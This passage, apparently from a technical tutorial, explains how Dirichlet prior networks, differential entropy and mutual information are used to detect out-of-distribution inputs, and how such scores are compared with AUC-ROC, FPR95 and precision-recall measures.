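Papers do not always specify which density they use. Mitros and colleagues report differential entropy for dropout and SWAG networks, neither of which outputs a density over the simplex. Their formula integrates over the input $x$, but the density inside the integral is that of the prediction $\hat y$, so the formula does not make clear which density they used.

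### Dirichlet distributions

The most common choice for a density on the simplex is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class. Write $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K)$ for a point on the simplex and $\alpha_0$ for the sum of the parameters. The density is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi\mid\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{c}\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1}$$

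Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to all positive numbers, with $\Gamma(n) = (n-1)!$ for whole numbers. The fraction in front only makes the density integrate to one.

The mean probability of class $c$ under the distribution is $m_c = \alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and the variance of that class's probability is $m_c(1-m_c)/(\alpha_0+1)$. Multiplying every parameter by the same factor therefore changes the spread but not the mean. The sum $\alpha_0$ is called the "precision" because the vectors cluster more tightly around their mean as it increases.

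The exponents $\alpha_c-1$ determine the density's shape. If every parameter is above 1, the density has a single peak inside the simplex. If every parameter equals 1, the exponents are zero, so the density is flat. If every parameter is below 1, the exponents are negative, so the density grows without limit towards the edges and corners, where some probabilities approach zero.

When the coordinates are probabilities, the flat density has the highest differential entropy of any density on the simplex. This maximum is $-\ln\,(K-1)!$ for $K$ classes, which is 0 for two classes, −0.69 for three, −12.8 for ten and −359 for 100. The score is therefore always negative with three or more classes, and its values are not comparable between classifiers with different numbers of classes.

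### A network that outputs the density

An ordinary Bayesian neural network induces a density over the simplex indirectly, through its posterior, but Malinin and Gales built a network that outputs such a density directly. They called it a prior network because its output is a prior over the class probabilities, and a Dirichlet prior network if that prior is a Dirichlet distribution. For each input, a Dirichlet prior network outputs the distribution's $K$ parameters $\alpha_c$ instead of $K$ probabilities.

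This adds a layer to the Bayesian average over networks:

$$p(y=c\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \iint \pi_c\; p(\pi\mid x,\theta)\; p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\pi\,d\theta$$

The term $\pi_c$ represents data uncertainty, the new term $p(\pi\mid x,\theta)$ represents distributional uncertainty, and the posterior $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$ represents uncertainty about the weights. In an ordinary network, the weights and the input determine a single probability vector, so $p(\pi\mid x,\theta)$ reduces to a point mass at that vector.

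One could draw many sets of weights and get a different Dirichlet from each, but Malinin and Gales assume that a single trained set is good enough. Their network therefore has no posterior over its weights and only imitates the density that a posterior might induce. It needs only one pass per input.

The training data must show the network where its density should be narrow and where it should be flat. Malinin and Gales minimise a sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

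$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\big\|\,p(\pi\mid x,\theta)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\big\|\,p(\pi\mid x,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The first expectation is over labelled training inputs and the second is over a set of outliers. For an outlier, the target is the flat Dirichlet, which treats all probability vectors as equally likely. For a training input, the target $\hat\alpha$ has a high precision, set by hand, and its mean puts almost all the probability on the correct class. Each of the other classes gets a small share $\varepsilon$, because a target with all its mass in a corner of the simplex makes optimisation difficult. With a precision of 1,000, ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the target has a parameter of 910 for the correct class and 10 for each of the others.

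Nobody has a sample of every input a classifier might receive, so the designer has to choose the outliers used in training. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales fitted a factor analysis model to the digits, then increased the variance of its hidden variables to generate images at the boundary of the digit data. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of objects. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) identifies this explicit outlier set as the difference between prior networks and evidential deep learning, a related method whose networks also output Dirichlet parameters. In *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Tsiligkaridis (2019) considers access to outliers during training unrealistic and trains a Dirichlet network without them. Researchers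 also disagree about whether a learned density should be interpreted as uncertainty.

Malinin and Gales (2019) identified a flaw in their original loss in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*. Suppose that a certain kind of digit is labelled 1 in half of the training examples and 5 in the other half, with targets (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1). On average, the network then has to match a mixture with one peak near each of two corners. A Dirichlet cannot have two separate high peaks away from the edges, and this direction of the divergence heavily penalises missing either one. The best compromise is roughly (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). Its precision is 0.7, although both targets had a precision of 103, so an ambiguous digit gets a spread-out density like the one intended for outliers. The third class also gets an average probability of 0.23, although none of these examples were labelled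 with it.

They fix this by swapping the two arguments of the divergence. The average target is then a single Dirichlet whose parameters are the averages of the targets' parameters, here (51, 51, 1). It has a narrow peak midway between the first two corners, as it should for an input that is ambiguous but familiar.

Once the network has produced its parameters, both scores follow without sampling. They need the digamma function $\psi$, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the average of $\ln\pi_c$ is $\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)$. Taking the logarithm of the density and averaging it gives

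$$h = \sum_c \ln\Gamma(\alpha_c) - \ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\big(\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)\big)$$

Mutual information here measures how much the label and the probability vector reveal about each other, where it earlier measured what the label and the weights reveal. The subtraction is the same, predictive entropy minus expected entropy. The expected entropy requires the average of $\pi_c\ln\pi_c$. The extra factor $\pi_c$ raises the exponent of $\pi_c$ in the density by one, which amounts to adding 1 to $\alpha_c$ and multiplying by $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. Hence

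$$I = -\sum_c\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} \;-\; \sum_c\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\psi(\alpha_c+1)\big)$$

Tsiligkaridis uses the same formula.

### Three Dirichlets with the same average

Suppose three inputs have symmetric Dirichlet distributions over three classes, with all parameters equal to 10 for the first input, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The mean probability vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for all three inputs, so they have the same predictive entropy, $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$.

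Two of the expected entropies are easy to check by hand, because the difference between the digamma function's values at two whole numbers is a sum of fractions. The expected entropy is $\psi(4)-\psi(2) = \frac12+\frac13 = 0.833$ when the parameters are 1, $\psi(31)-\psi(11) = \frac1{11}+\dots+\frac1{30} = 1.066$ when they are 10, and $\psi(1.3)-\psi(1.1) = 0.255$ when they are 0.1. The formula for $h$ gives the differential entropies.

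| Parameters | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.066 | 0.033 | −2.27 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.844 | −13.02 |

Mutual information is highest and differential entropy is lowest when the parameters are 0.1, because of where the vectors lie. With parameters of 10, they cluster in the middle of the triangle, where each class has a probability of about a third (standard deviation 0.08). With parameters of 1, they are equally likely to lie anywhere in the triangle, and 3% of them give some class a probability above 0.9. With parameters of 0.1, most of them lie close to a corner, and 66% give some class a probability above 0.9.

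Vectors in different corners differ strongly, so mutual information is high and rises towards its maximum of $\ln 3$ as the parameters shrink towards zero. Differential entropy is low because it measures the area the vectors occupy, and the corners are small. In the coordinates $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, the flat density fills the whole triangle, which has an area of 0.5. The effective area $e^{h}$ is 0.10 for parameters of 10 and about two millionths for parameters of 0.1.

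The shoe from the digit example resembles the case with parameters of 0.1, since each sampled network was confident and no two chose the same digit. Its differential entropy would therefore be low, and a detector that flags high scores would accept it. If the networks' predictions for an unfamiliar input were instead spread evenly over the simplex, its differential entropy would be the highest possible.

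Researchers disagree about how a measure of ignorance should behave. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* takes the flat density to represent complete ignorance and requires epistemic uncertainty to be highest there. Mutual information fails this requirement. With two classes and entropy in bits, it is 0.28 for the flat density and reaches its maximum of 1 when half the mass sits on certainty of one class and half on certainty of the other. That density rules out a random outcome, so it does not represent complete ignorance. The paper also requires uncertainty to stay the same when a density moves without changing its spread. Mutual information fails this requirement too, since it is 0.04 bits for a uniform density on probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for one from 0.45 to 0.85. Differential entropy meets both requirements, since it is highest for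 the flat density and equals $\ln 0.4 = -0.92$ for both of the narrower ones. But its negative values violate the paper's simplest requirement, that uncertainty never be negative.

For detection, however, the score only has to match the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which a designer can choose. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, print nearly the same figures for the parameters of 10 and 0.1. They trained a Dirichlet prior network to produce parameters below 1 on outliers, to distinguish them from ambiguous training inputs, for which earlier training had produced densities that were too flat. When one image from CIFAR-10 was paired at random with an unfamiliar one from TinyImageNet, the unfamiliar image had the higher mutual information in 99.0% of pairs but the higher differential entropy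 in only 6.0%. Differential entropy therefore also separated the two sources well, but ranked them the wrong way round. Tsiligkaridis avoids this reversal by adding 1 to each network output, so no parameter can fall below 1. For symmetric Dirichlets, the two scores then give the same order.

The order also depends on whether the density is over probabilities or logits. The density over logits is the density over probabilities times the product $\pi_1\pi_2\cdots\pi_K$ (Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig, 2020, *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*). Changing from probabilities to logits therefore increases the differential entropy by minus the average logarithm of that product, or $-\sum_c(\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0))$. With the third logit fixed at zero, the entropies over the other two are 1.13, 3.81 and 7.74 for parameters of 10, 1 and 0.1, the same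 order as for mutual information.

Logits are not preferable in general. Nandy and colleagues compare two Dirichlets with the same precision, one with parameters (34, 34, 34) and one with (0.01, 0.01, 101.98), a nearly certain prediction of the third class. Their differential entropies are −3.45 and −199.1 over probabilities, and the same conversion gives −0.1 and 11.2 over logits. The nearly certain prediction has the higher score over logits because the logits of the two rejected classes range over very large negative values, all of which correspond to probabilities close to zero. A detector that used logits would flag such an input because of variation that has no effect on the prediction.

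### From posterior samples to a density

Malinin and Gales leave the differential entropy column blank for dropout networks, and Nandy and colleagues write that it cannot be computed for dropout or deep ensembles. That is correct if one has only the $M$ sampled predictions. Computing a value requires first fitting a density to those predictions or to their logits.

**Fitting a Dirichlet to the predictions.** One can fit a Dirichlet to the $M$ probability vectors by maximum likelihood. Malinin and Gales mention this as a training method when sampled probability vectors are available for every input, and it also works for a single input after training. The fitted parameters make $\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)$ equal to the average of $\ln p_c^{(m)}$ over the samples for every class $c$. The logarithms make the fit sensitive to very small probabilities, and it fails if any probability is exactly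 zero.

A simpler fit matches the average and the variance. With two classes, an average of $m$ and a variance of $v$ give a precision of $m(1-m)/v-1$. The table applies this formula to the pairs of predictions used earlier to compare predictive entropy with mutual information. Each prediction is written as the probability of the first class.

| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Mutual information | Fitted precision | Differential entropy |
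|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | infinite | minus infinity |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.04 | −43.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.063 | 7.3 | −0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 590 | −3.9 |

The opposed predictions 0.99 and 0.01 have by far the highest mutual information, but the density fitted to them has a differential entropy well below that of the density fitted to 0.99 and 0.98, which nearly agree. The entropy is lower for the opposed pair because the fitted density puts almost all its mass near 0 and 1.

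A Dirichlet also restricts the shape of the cloud. For a given average, the precision alone sets the variance of every class. Suppose every sampled network assigns a digit a one-third chance of being a 1, but the networks split the rest differently between 5 and 7, which also average one-third each. The variance across the networks is zero for the 1 and positive for the 5 and 7, but any Dirichlet with that average gives all three classes the same variance.

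**Estimating the entropy from nearest neighbours.** The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate, which bears the names of its inventors, does without a family of densities. Where points are dense, each one has a close neighbour, so the distances reveal the local density. If $r_m$ is the distance from point $m$ to its nearest neighbour, the estimate is

$$\hat h = \psi(M)-\psi(1)+\ln V_d+\frac{d}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln r_m$$

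where $d = K-1$ is the dimension of the simplex and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that many dimensions. The user still has to decide whether to measure distances between probabilities or between logits.

The estimate assumes that the density is roughly constant within each point's distance to its neighbour. This requires many samples, particularly in the nine-dimensional simplex of predictions over ten digits, where an error that halves every distance lowers the estimate by $9\ln 2 = 6.2$ nats. Two identical predictions make it minus infinity. According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because of the computation needed to train them, so they undersample thinly populated regions of the simplex. Dropout and SWAG can supply hundreds of samples with less computation. Even with more samples,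 the estimate is low when the predictions of confident networks cluster in different corners of the simplex, because nearly every prediction has a close neighbour in its own corner.

**Mapping a Gaussian over logits to a Dirichlet.** The so-called Laplace bridge uses the logits instead of the probabilities. MacKay found in 1998 that a Dirichlet looks much more like a Gaussian when one writes it as a density over logits. The product in the conversion formula raises each exponent from $\alpha_c-1$ to $\alpha_c$, so the exponents stay positive and the density has a single peak even when the parameters are below 1. MacKay went from the Dirichlet to the Gaussian. *Kernel Topic Models* (2011) supplied a map in the opposite direction, and Hobbhahn and colleagues applied it to Bayesian neural networks. If the logit of class $c$ has mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\Sigma_{cc}$, the Dirichlet parameters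 are

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{\Sigma_{cc}}\left(1-\frac{2}{K}+\frac{e^{\mu_c}}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\mu_k}\right)$$

A Gaussian posterior over the weights gives approximately Gaussian logits if one treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values. For large networks, Hobbhahn and colleagues keep only the uncertainty in the last layer. They note that the mean and variance of the logits could also come from Monte Carlo samples, which would allow the method to be used with dropout. Since the map in MacKay's direction describes logits that sum to zero, anyone using samples should first subtract each sample's mean logit from its logits. Otherwise the variances include shifts common to all the logits, which don't affect the softmax output.

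In their OOD tests, the bridge was on average about 400 times faster than drawing 1,000 samples and detected OOD inputs about as well. *laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library for Laplace approximations, reports that the bridge often gives the best-calibrated probabilities when the variances are large. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses the bridge to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer.

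The bridge assumes that the logits are Gaussian, and its formula ignores correlations between them. The reversal in the three-Dirichlet example also occurs with the bridge. With three classes and equal mean logits, the formula reduces to $\alpha_c = 2/(3\Sigma_{cc})$, so the example's parameters of 10, 1 and 0.1 correspond to logit variances of 0.067, 0.67 and 6.7. Differential entropy rises with the variance up to 0.67 and then falls. With ten classes, it peaks at a variance of 0.9. A shoe whose logits vary far more than that between posterior samples can therefore have lower differential entropy than a digit whose logits vary moderately, whereas mutual information keeps rising with the variance.

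**Reading exponentiated logits as parameters.** The simplest option sets $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$. The mean of the resulting Dirichlet is the softmax output, so every ordinary classifier can be read as a Dirichlet network. The precision is the sum of the exponentiated logits. Ordinary training does not determine it, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit. Malinin and Gales introduced their special training method for this reason.

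In the softmax example, one picture has logits of 6 and 0, and the other has logits of 1 and −5. Their precisions are 412 and 2.8, their differential entropies are −45 and −1,294, and their mutual informations are 0.009 and 0.097. The picture with the lower logits has higher mutual information, but its differential entropy is lower by more than 1,200 nats. Using either measure as an OOD score assumes that the overall level of the logits reflects how familiar the input is.

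This reading also leaves out the posterior when it uses a single set of weights. With $M$ sets, each input has $M$ Dirichlets. The average of their differential entropies measures how wide the individual densities are, but not how far apart they are. The entropy of their mixture depends on both, but it has no closed form, so one has to estimate it by drawing vectors from the mixture and averaging the negative logarithm of its density.

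## Comparing scores by AUC-ROC

Invented predictions can show that predictive entropy, mutual information and differential entropy rank inputs differently, but not which ranking works best on real data. Researchers usually compare the rankings by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often written AUROC). The area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution input.

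### From two datasets to one number

The network trains on one dataset. Held-out images from that dataset serve as in-distribution inputs, and images from a second dataset as OOD inputs. Raina, for instance, trained a Bayesian network on MNIST and compared 5,000 random digits with 5,000 images each from FashionMNIST and three sets of unfamiliar characters. Each image then gets a score that does not depend on its label.

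The detector flags an input as OOD when its score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from above the highest score to below the lowest.

Suppose four digits score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and three shoes score 0.25, 0.8 and 1.0.

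| Threshold just below | Shoes flagged | Digits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The curve rises by 1/3 whenever the threshold passes a shoe and moves right by 1/4 whenever it passes a digit. The area under it therefore consists of four strips, one per digit, each 1/4 wide and as high as the share of shoes that score above that digit. The height is 1/3 for the digit at 0.9, 2/3 for the one at 0.3, and 1 for the other two, so the area is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75.

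Counting pairs gives the same result. There are 12 ways to pair a shoe with a digit. The shoe at 0.25 outscores two digits, the shoe at 0.8 outscores three and the shoe at 1.0 outscores all four, which makes 9 correct pairs out of 12, or 0.75. For $n_O$ OOD inputs with scores $s_j$ and $n_I$ in-distribution inputs with scores $t_i$,

$$A = \frac{1}{n_O\,n_I}\sum_{j=1}^{n_O}\sum_{i=1}^{n_I}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_j>t_i]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_j=t_i]\Big)$$

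where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half a correct pair.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and noted that the average over pairs is the Wilcoxon statistic, already well known to statisticians. In their example, a reader rated CT scans of 58 healthy and 51 diseased patients on a five-point scale. Of the 2,958 pairs of one healthy and one diseased patient, 2,642 were ranked correctly, counting each tie as half, which gives an area of 0.893. The equivalence holds however the scores are distributed.

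An ordinary network has zero mutual information for every input, so every in-distribution input ties with every OOD input and the AUC-ROC is exactly 0.5. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) reports this value for an ordinary network trained on adult intensive-care records and tested with newborn records as OOD inputs.

### Different units and hidden differences

The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Converting mutual information from nats to bits has no effect, and neither does replacing a differential entropy $h$ with the effective volume $e^h$. One can therefore compare a score that is never negative with one that is always negative, such as differential entropy over the class probabilities for ten digits.

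The same property means that AUC-ROC does not measure calibration. A mutual information of 0.3 nats is not a probability that an input is OOD, and the area would be the same if every value were ten times as large. AUC-ROC also does not show how hard it is to find a good threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) argues that the usual measures take too little account of the threshold, and proposes an area under a "threshold curve" that penalises poor separation between the two groups of scores. However, the size of a gap depends on the scale of the score, so such a measure loses some of the independence from units that makes AUC-ROC convenient.

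A detector can also have an AUC-ROC well above 0.5 and be almost useless at the threshold someone needs. In an experiment in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a detector with an AUC-ROC of 0.611 accepted 91.6% of OOD inputs when its threshold was set to accept at least 95% of in-distribution inputs. A detector with random scores would have accepted about 95% of the OOD inputs.

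Two scores can have the same AUC-ROC but behave very differently at low error rates, because their ROC curves can cross. Suppose score A ranks 60% of OOD inputs above every in-distribution input and mixes the other 40% evenly with the in-distribution inputs. Score B ranks 60% of in-distribution inputs below every OOD input and mixes the other 40% evenly with the OOD inputs. Both areas are 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

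| Score | Area | OOD inputs caught at 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 95% of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 62% | 87.5% |
| B | 0.8 | 12.5% | 38% |

Someone who can tolerate few false alarms should choose A, and someone who must catch nearly everything should choose B.

The area also does not identify which inputs a score gets wrong. In the example with three shoes, swapping the scores of the first and last shoes leaves the area at 0.75, but a different shoe now ranks below two of the digits. If predictive entropy and mutual information have equal areas, they may fail on the same inputs or on different ones. Only an input-by-input comparison can show which. The difference matters because two scores that make different errors might work better in combination.

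### Areas below one half

An area below 0.5 means OOD inputs tend to score lower than in-distribution inputs. Reversing the sign of the score turns an area $A$ into $1-A$. The 6.0% that Nandy and colleagues found for differential entropy would become 94.0%.

Reversing the sign after seeing the result is legitimate only if the same direction will hold for other OOD inputs. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), detectors of unusual events in surveillance video worked on footage from their own training dataset but performed at chance on average on other datasets. One type had an average AUC of 0.497 across datasets and a lowest AUC of 0.354. Reversing its sign would have raised the AUC in that worst case but lowered it wherever it was above 0.5.

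The area can be exactly 0.5 even when the two groups have different scores. This happens if half of the OOD inputs score above every digit and the other half score below, although two thresholds would then separate the groups perfectly. Differential entropy could produce this pattern if the sampled predictions spread evenly over the simplex for some OOD inputs and gathered in different corners for the others.

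### FPR95 and the positive class

FPR95 is one point on the ROC curve, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on which class is positive. *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

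The choice of convention can reverse a comparison. Under the first, the invented score A has an FPR95 of 87.5% and B has 38%. Under the second, the two values swap.

The reader has to check which group the 95% in a metric such as FPR95 refers to, because this does not always follow from which class the paper calls positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but still sets the FPR95 threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of in-distribution data correctly. Raina also calls OOD inputs positive and reports the share of them that the detector misses at that threshold as FNR95, for "false negative rate", noting that it is comparable to what papers that call in-distribution inputs positive report as FPR95.

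AUC-ROC is safer because it stays the same when the positive class is switched, provided the sign of the score is switched too. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, treat in-distribution inputs as positive and use minus the predictive entropy as the score. Their area $A$ is still the fraction of pairs in which the OOD input has the higher entropy. Changing only the sign or only the positive class would give $1-A$.

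The same score often does best on both the area and FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, found that the same detector was best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. In one of Raina's comparisons, however, mutual information and a score based on logits had nearly equal areas (89.79% and 89.76%) but missed 53.5% and 44.4% of OOD images, respectively.

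### Precision, recall and rare OOD inputs

Each axis of the ROC curve is a rate within a single class, so the area under the curve does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Users may care more about precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. If 1% of future inputs are OOD and the detector uses score A with a false alarm rate of 5%, it catches 62% of the OOD inputs, but only about 11% of its alarms are correct.

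The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. A common way to compute the area under it is to average the precisions at the points where the threshold passes an OOD input. For the three shoes, these are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. If there were ten copies of every digit, the precisions would be 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, which average 0.43, but the area under the ROC curve would still be 0.75.

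*What Information Matters?* recommends the precision-recall area when OOD inputs are rare, because AUC-ROC can then look too optimistic. However, researchers usually choose the mix of inputs in a benchmark. If they use equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs, the measured precision may be far from the precision in deployment, so the precision-recall area is informative only if the test mix resembles the mix expected there.

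The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on which class is positive. With digits as the positive class and inputs ranked from lowest score to highest, the same seven inputs give 0.85 instead of 0.76. OpenMIBOOD reports the harmonic mean of the two versions as its main precision-recall result. An uninformative score gets an area equal to the positive class's share of the inputs, rather than 0.5. The ordinary network of Toure and Stephens gives every input the same score, so its two areas are 0.544 and 0.456, because 54.4% of the test records came from newborns.

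### How large a gap has to be

A different random selection of test inputs would give a slightly different area. Hanley and McNeil give an approximate standard error for this variation:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_O-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_I-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_O\,n_I}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random in-distribution input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random in-distribution inputs. Both depend on how the scores are distributed. The formulas $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ are exact for exponential distributions, and Hanley and McNeil found that they are usually close enough for other distributions.

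For an area of 0.90 and 5,000 inputs of each kind, $Q_1 = 0.818$ and $Q_2 = 0.853$. The standard error is 0.0032, or about 0.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 points either way. With the same area and 500 inputs of each kind, the standard error is 1.0 points. For an area of 0.98 and 5,000 inputs of each kind, it is 0.14 points.

If two scores were computed on separate sets of inputs, the standard error of the difference between their areas would be $\sqrt2$ times that of one area, or 0.45 points at an area of 0.90. Predictive entropy and mutual information are normally computed on the same inputs, so their areas are correlated, because an unusually hard set of inputs tends to lower both. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to allow for this correlation. If the two areas have a correlation of $r$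 and equal standard errors, the factor becomes $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With $r = 0.9$, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.14 points, so a gap of half a point could be well beyond sampling error even though the two confidence intervals overlap.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Toure and Stephens trained each kind of model five times on the intensive-care records. For the models with more than one set of weights, the AUC-ROC of mutual information had a standard deviation of 1.8 to 7.3 points, depending on the method. With a test set the size of theirs and an AUC-ROC of 0.8, sampling the inputs would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. Margaryan and Hamelryck found standard deviations of 2.4 points or more over three runs when they scored FashionMNIST images by predictive entropy.

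A fair comparison of two scores should repeat the training, compute the difference in AUC-ROC between the scores within each run, and measure how much it varies across runs. Because both scores use the same network, part of the variation between runs cancels in the difference. Thousands of test images cannot replace the extra runs, because they only make the result for one trained network more precise.

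### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

Each AUC-ROC is computed from a pair of datasets, one in-distribution and one OOD, so the claim "mutual information detects OOD inputs with an AUC-ROC of 0.95" is incomplete unless it names both. Researchers call an OOD dataset near if it resembles the training data and far if it does not, so for a digit classifier, images of letters are nearer than images of shoes.

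The distance depends on both the training data and the OOD set. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured it with CLIP, a network that represents images and texts in a common space, and sorted datasets into near, mid and far groups. SVHN, a collection of house-number images, fell in the mid group for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but in the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet. For convolutional networks, the best type of score also changed with distance. They used single networks without posterior samples, so their result does not show how the three Bayesian scores would change, but it is a reason not to average results for near and far datasets into one figure.

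Near datasets carry a further risk, because some of their images may show classes from the training data. If 10% of the supposed OOD inputs do, each of them should score higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input only about half the time. A detector that separated everything else perfectly would then get an area of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detectors could exceed this only by chance or by recognising some other difference between the datasets. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces poor results on a near-OOD benchmark to an error of this kind, in which one of the "OOD" classes had been in the data used to fit the detector.

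### Choosing a score before the test

Predictive entropy and mutual information have no parameters to fit to OOD data, but a researcher still chooses among scores, approximate posteriors, priors and ways of estimating a density. Trying every combination on the OOD test set and reporting the best one inflates the reported AUC-ROC.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this inflation for detectors that use a single network's features. They fitted each detector either on half of an OOD dataset, testing it on the other half, or only on other OOD datasets. In the first case, a detector can't benefit from memorising individual images, but it can still learn what distinguishes that dataset. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, a linear detector using all features reached an AUC-ROC of 94.5% when fitted on half of the test dataset and 74.7% when fitted only on other datasets.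 A score that required no fitting reached 80.8%, so fitting made detection of new datasets worse.

Tuning a single constant on the target dataset inflated AUC-ROC by only 0.5 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 1.5 points for those trained on CIFAR-100. Tuning it on a separate validation dataset caused no inflation on average. Choosing one of three scores is a similarly small decision, so it probably causes little inflation, but even that could affect the comparison, because two scores may differ by only half a point.

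A separate OOD validation set only partly solves the problem. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of set could change both the FPR95 of existing detectors and their ranking. They instead train new networks with some classes left out of the training data, then use those classes as OOD inputs for tuning. For MNIST, one could train several networks, each without two of the digits, and choose the score that best detects the missing digits. This needs no outside data, but a missing digit is a near-OOD input, and the score that detects it best may not be the best for less similar inputs, such as images of shoes.

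## How ambiguous training data separates the three scores

If every in-distribution image is easy to classify, the sampled networks all give it a confident prediction, so predictive entropy and mutual information are both low. Either score can then detect OOD inputs, provided it rises on them. Ambiguous images in the training data make predictive entropy less reliable, because it can be as high for an illegible digit as for an OOD image such as a shoe. Malinin and Gales tested both situations in 2018. On noisy digits, mutual information from one of their networks had an AUC-ROC of 22.3%, far worse than chance.

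### Clean digits and photographs

Malinin and Gales trained networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. For each training set, they compared an ordinary network, the same network with dropout left on at test time, and a Dirichlet prior network. The OOD images came from SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), Semeion (handwritten digits without the empty border that MNIST digits have), LSUN (photographs of scenes) and TinyImageNet. The table gives the AUC-ROC in per cent.

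| Training set | OOD set | Dropout: predictive entropy | Dropout: mutual information | Prior network: predictive entropy | Prior network: mutual information | Prior network: differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 99.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Semeion | 95.3 | 95.4 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 98.4 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
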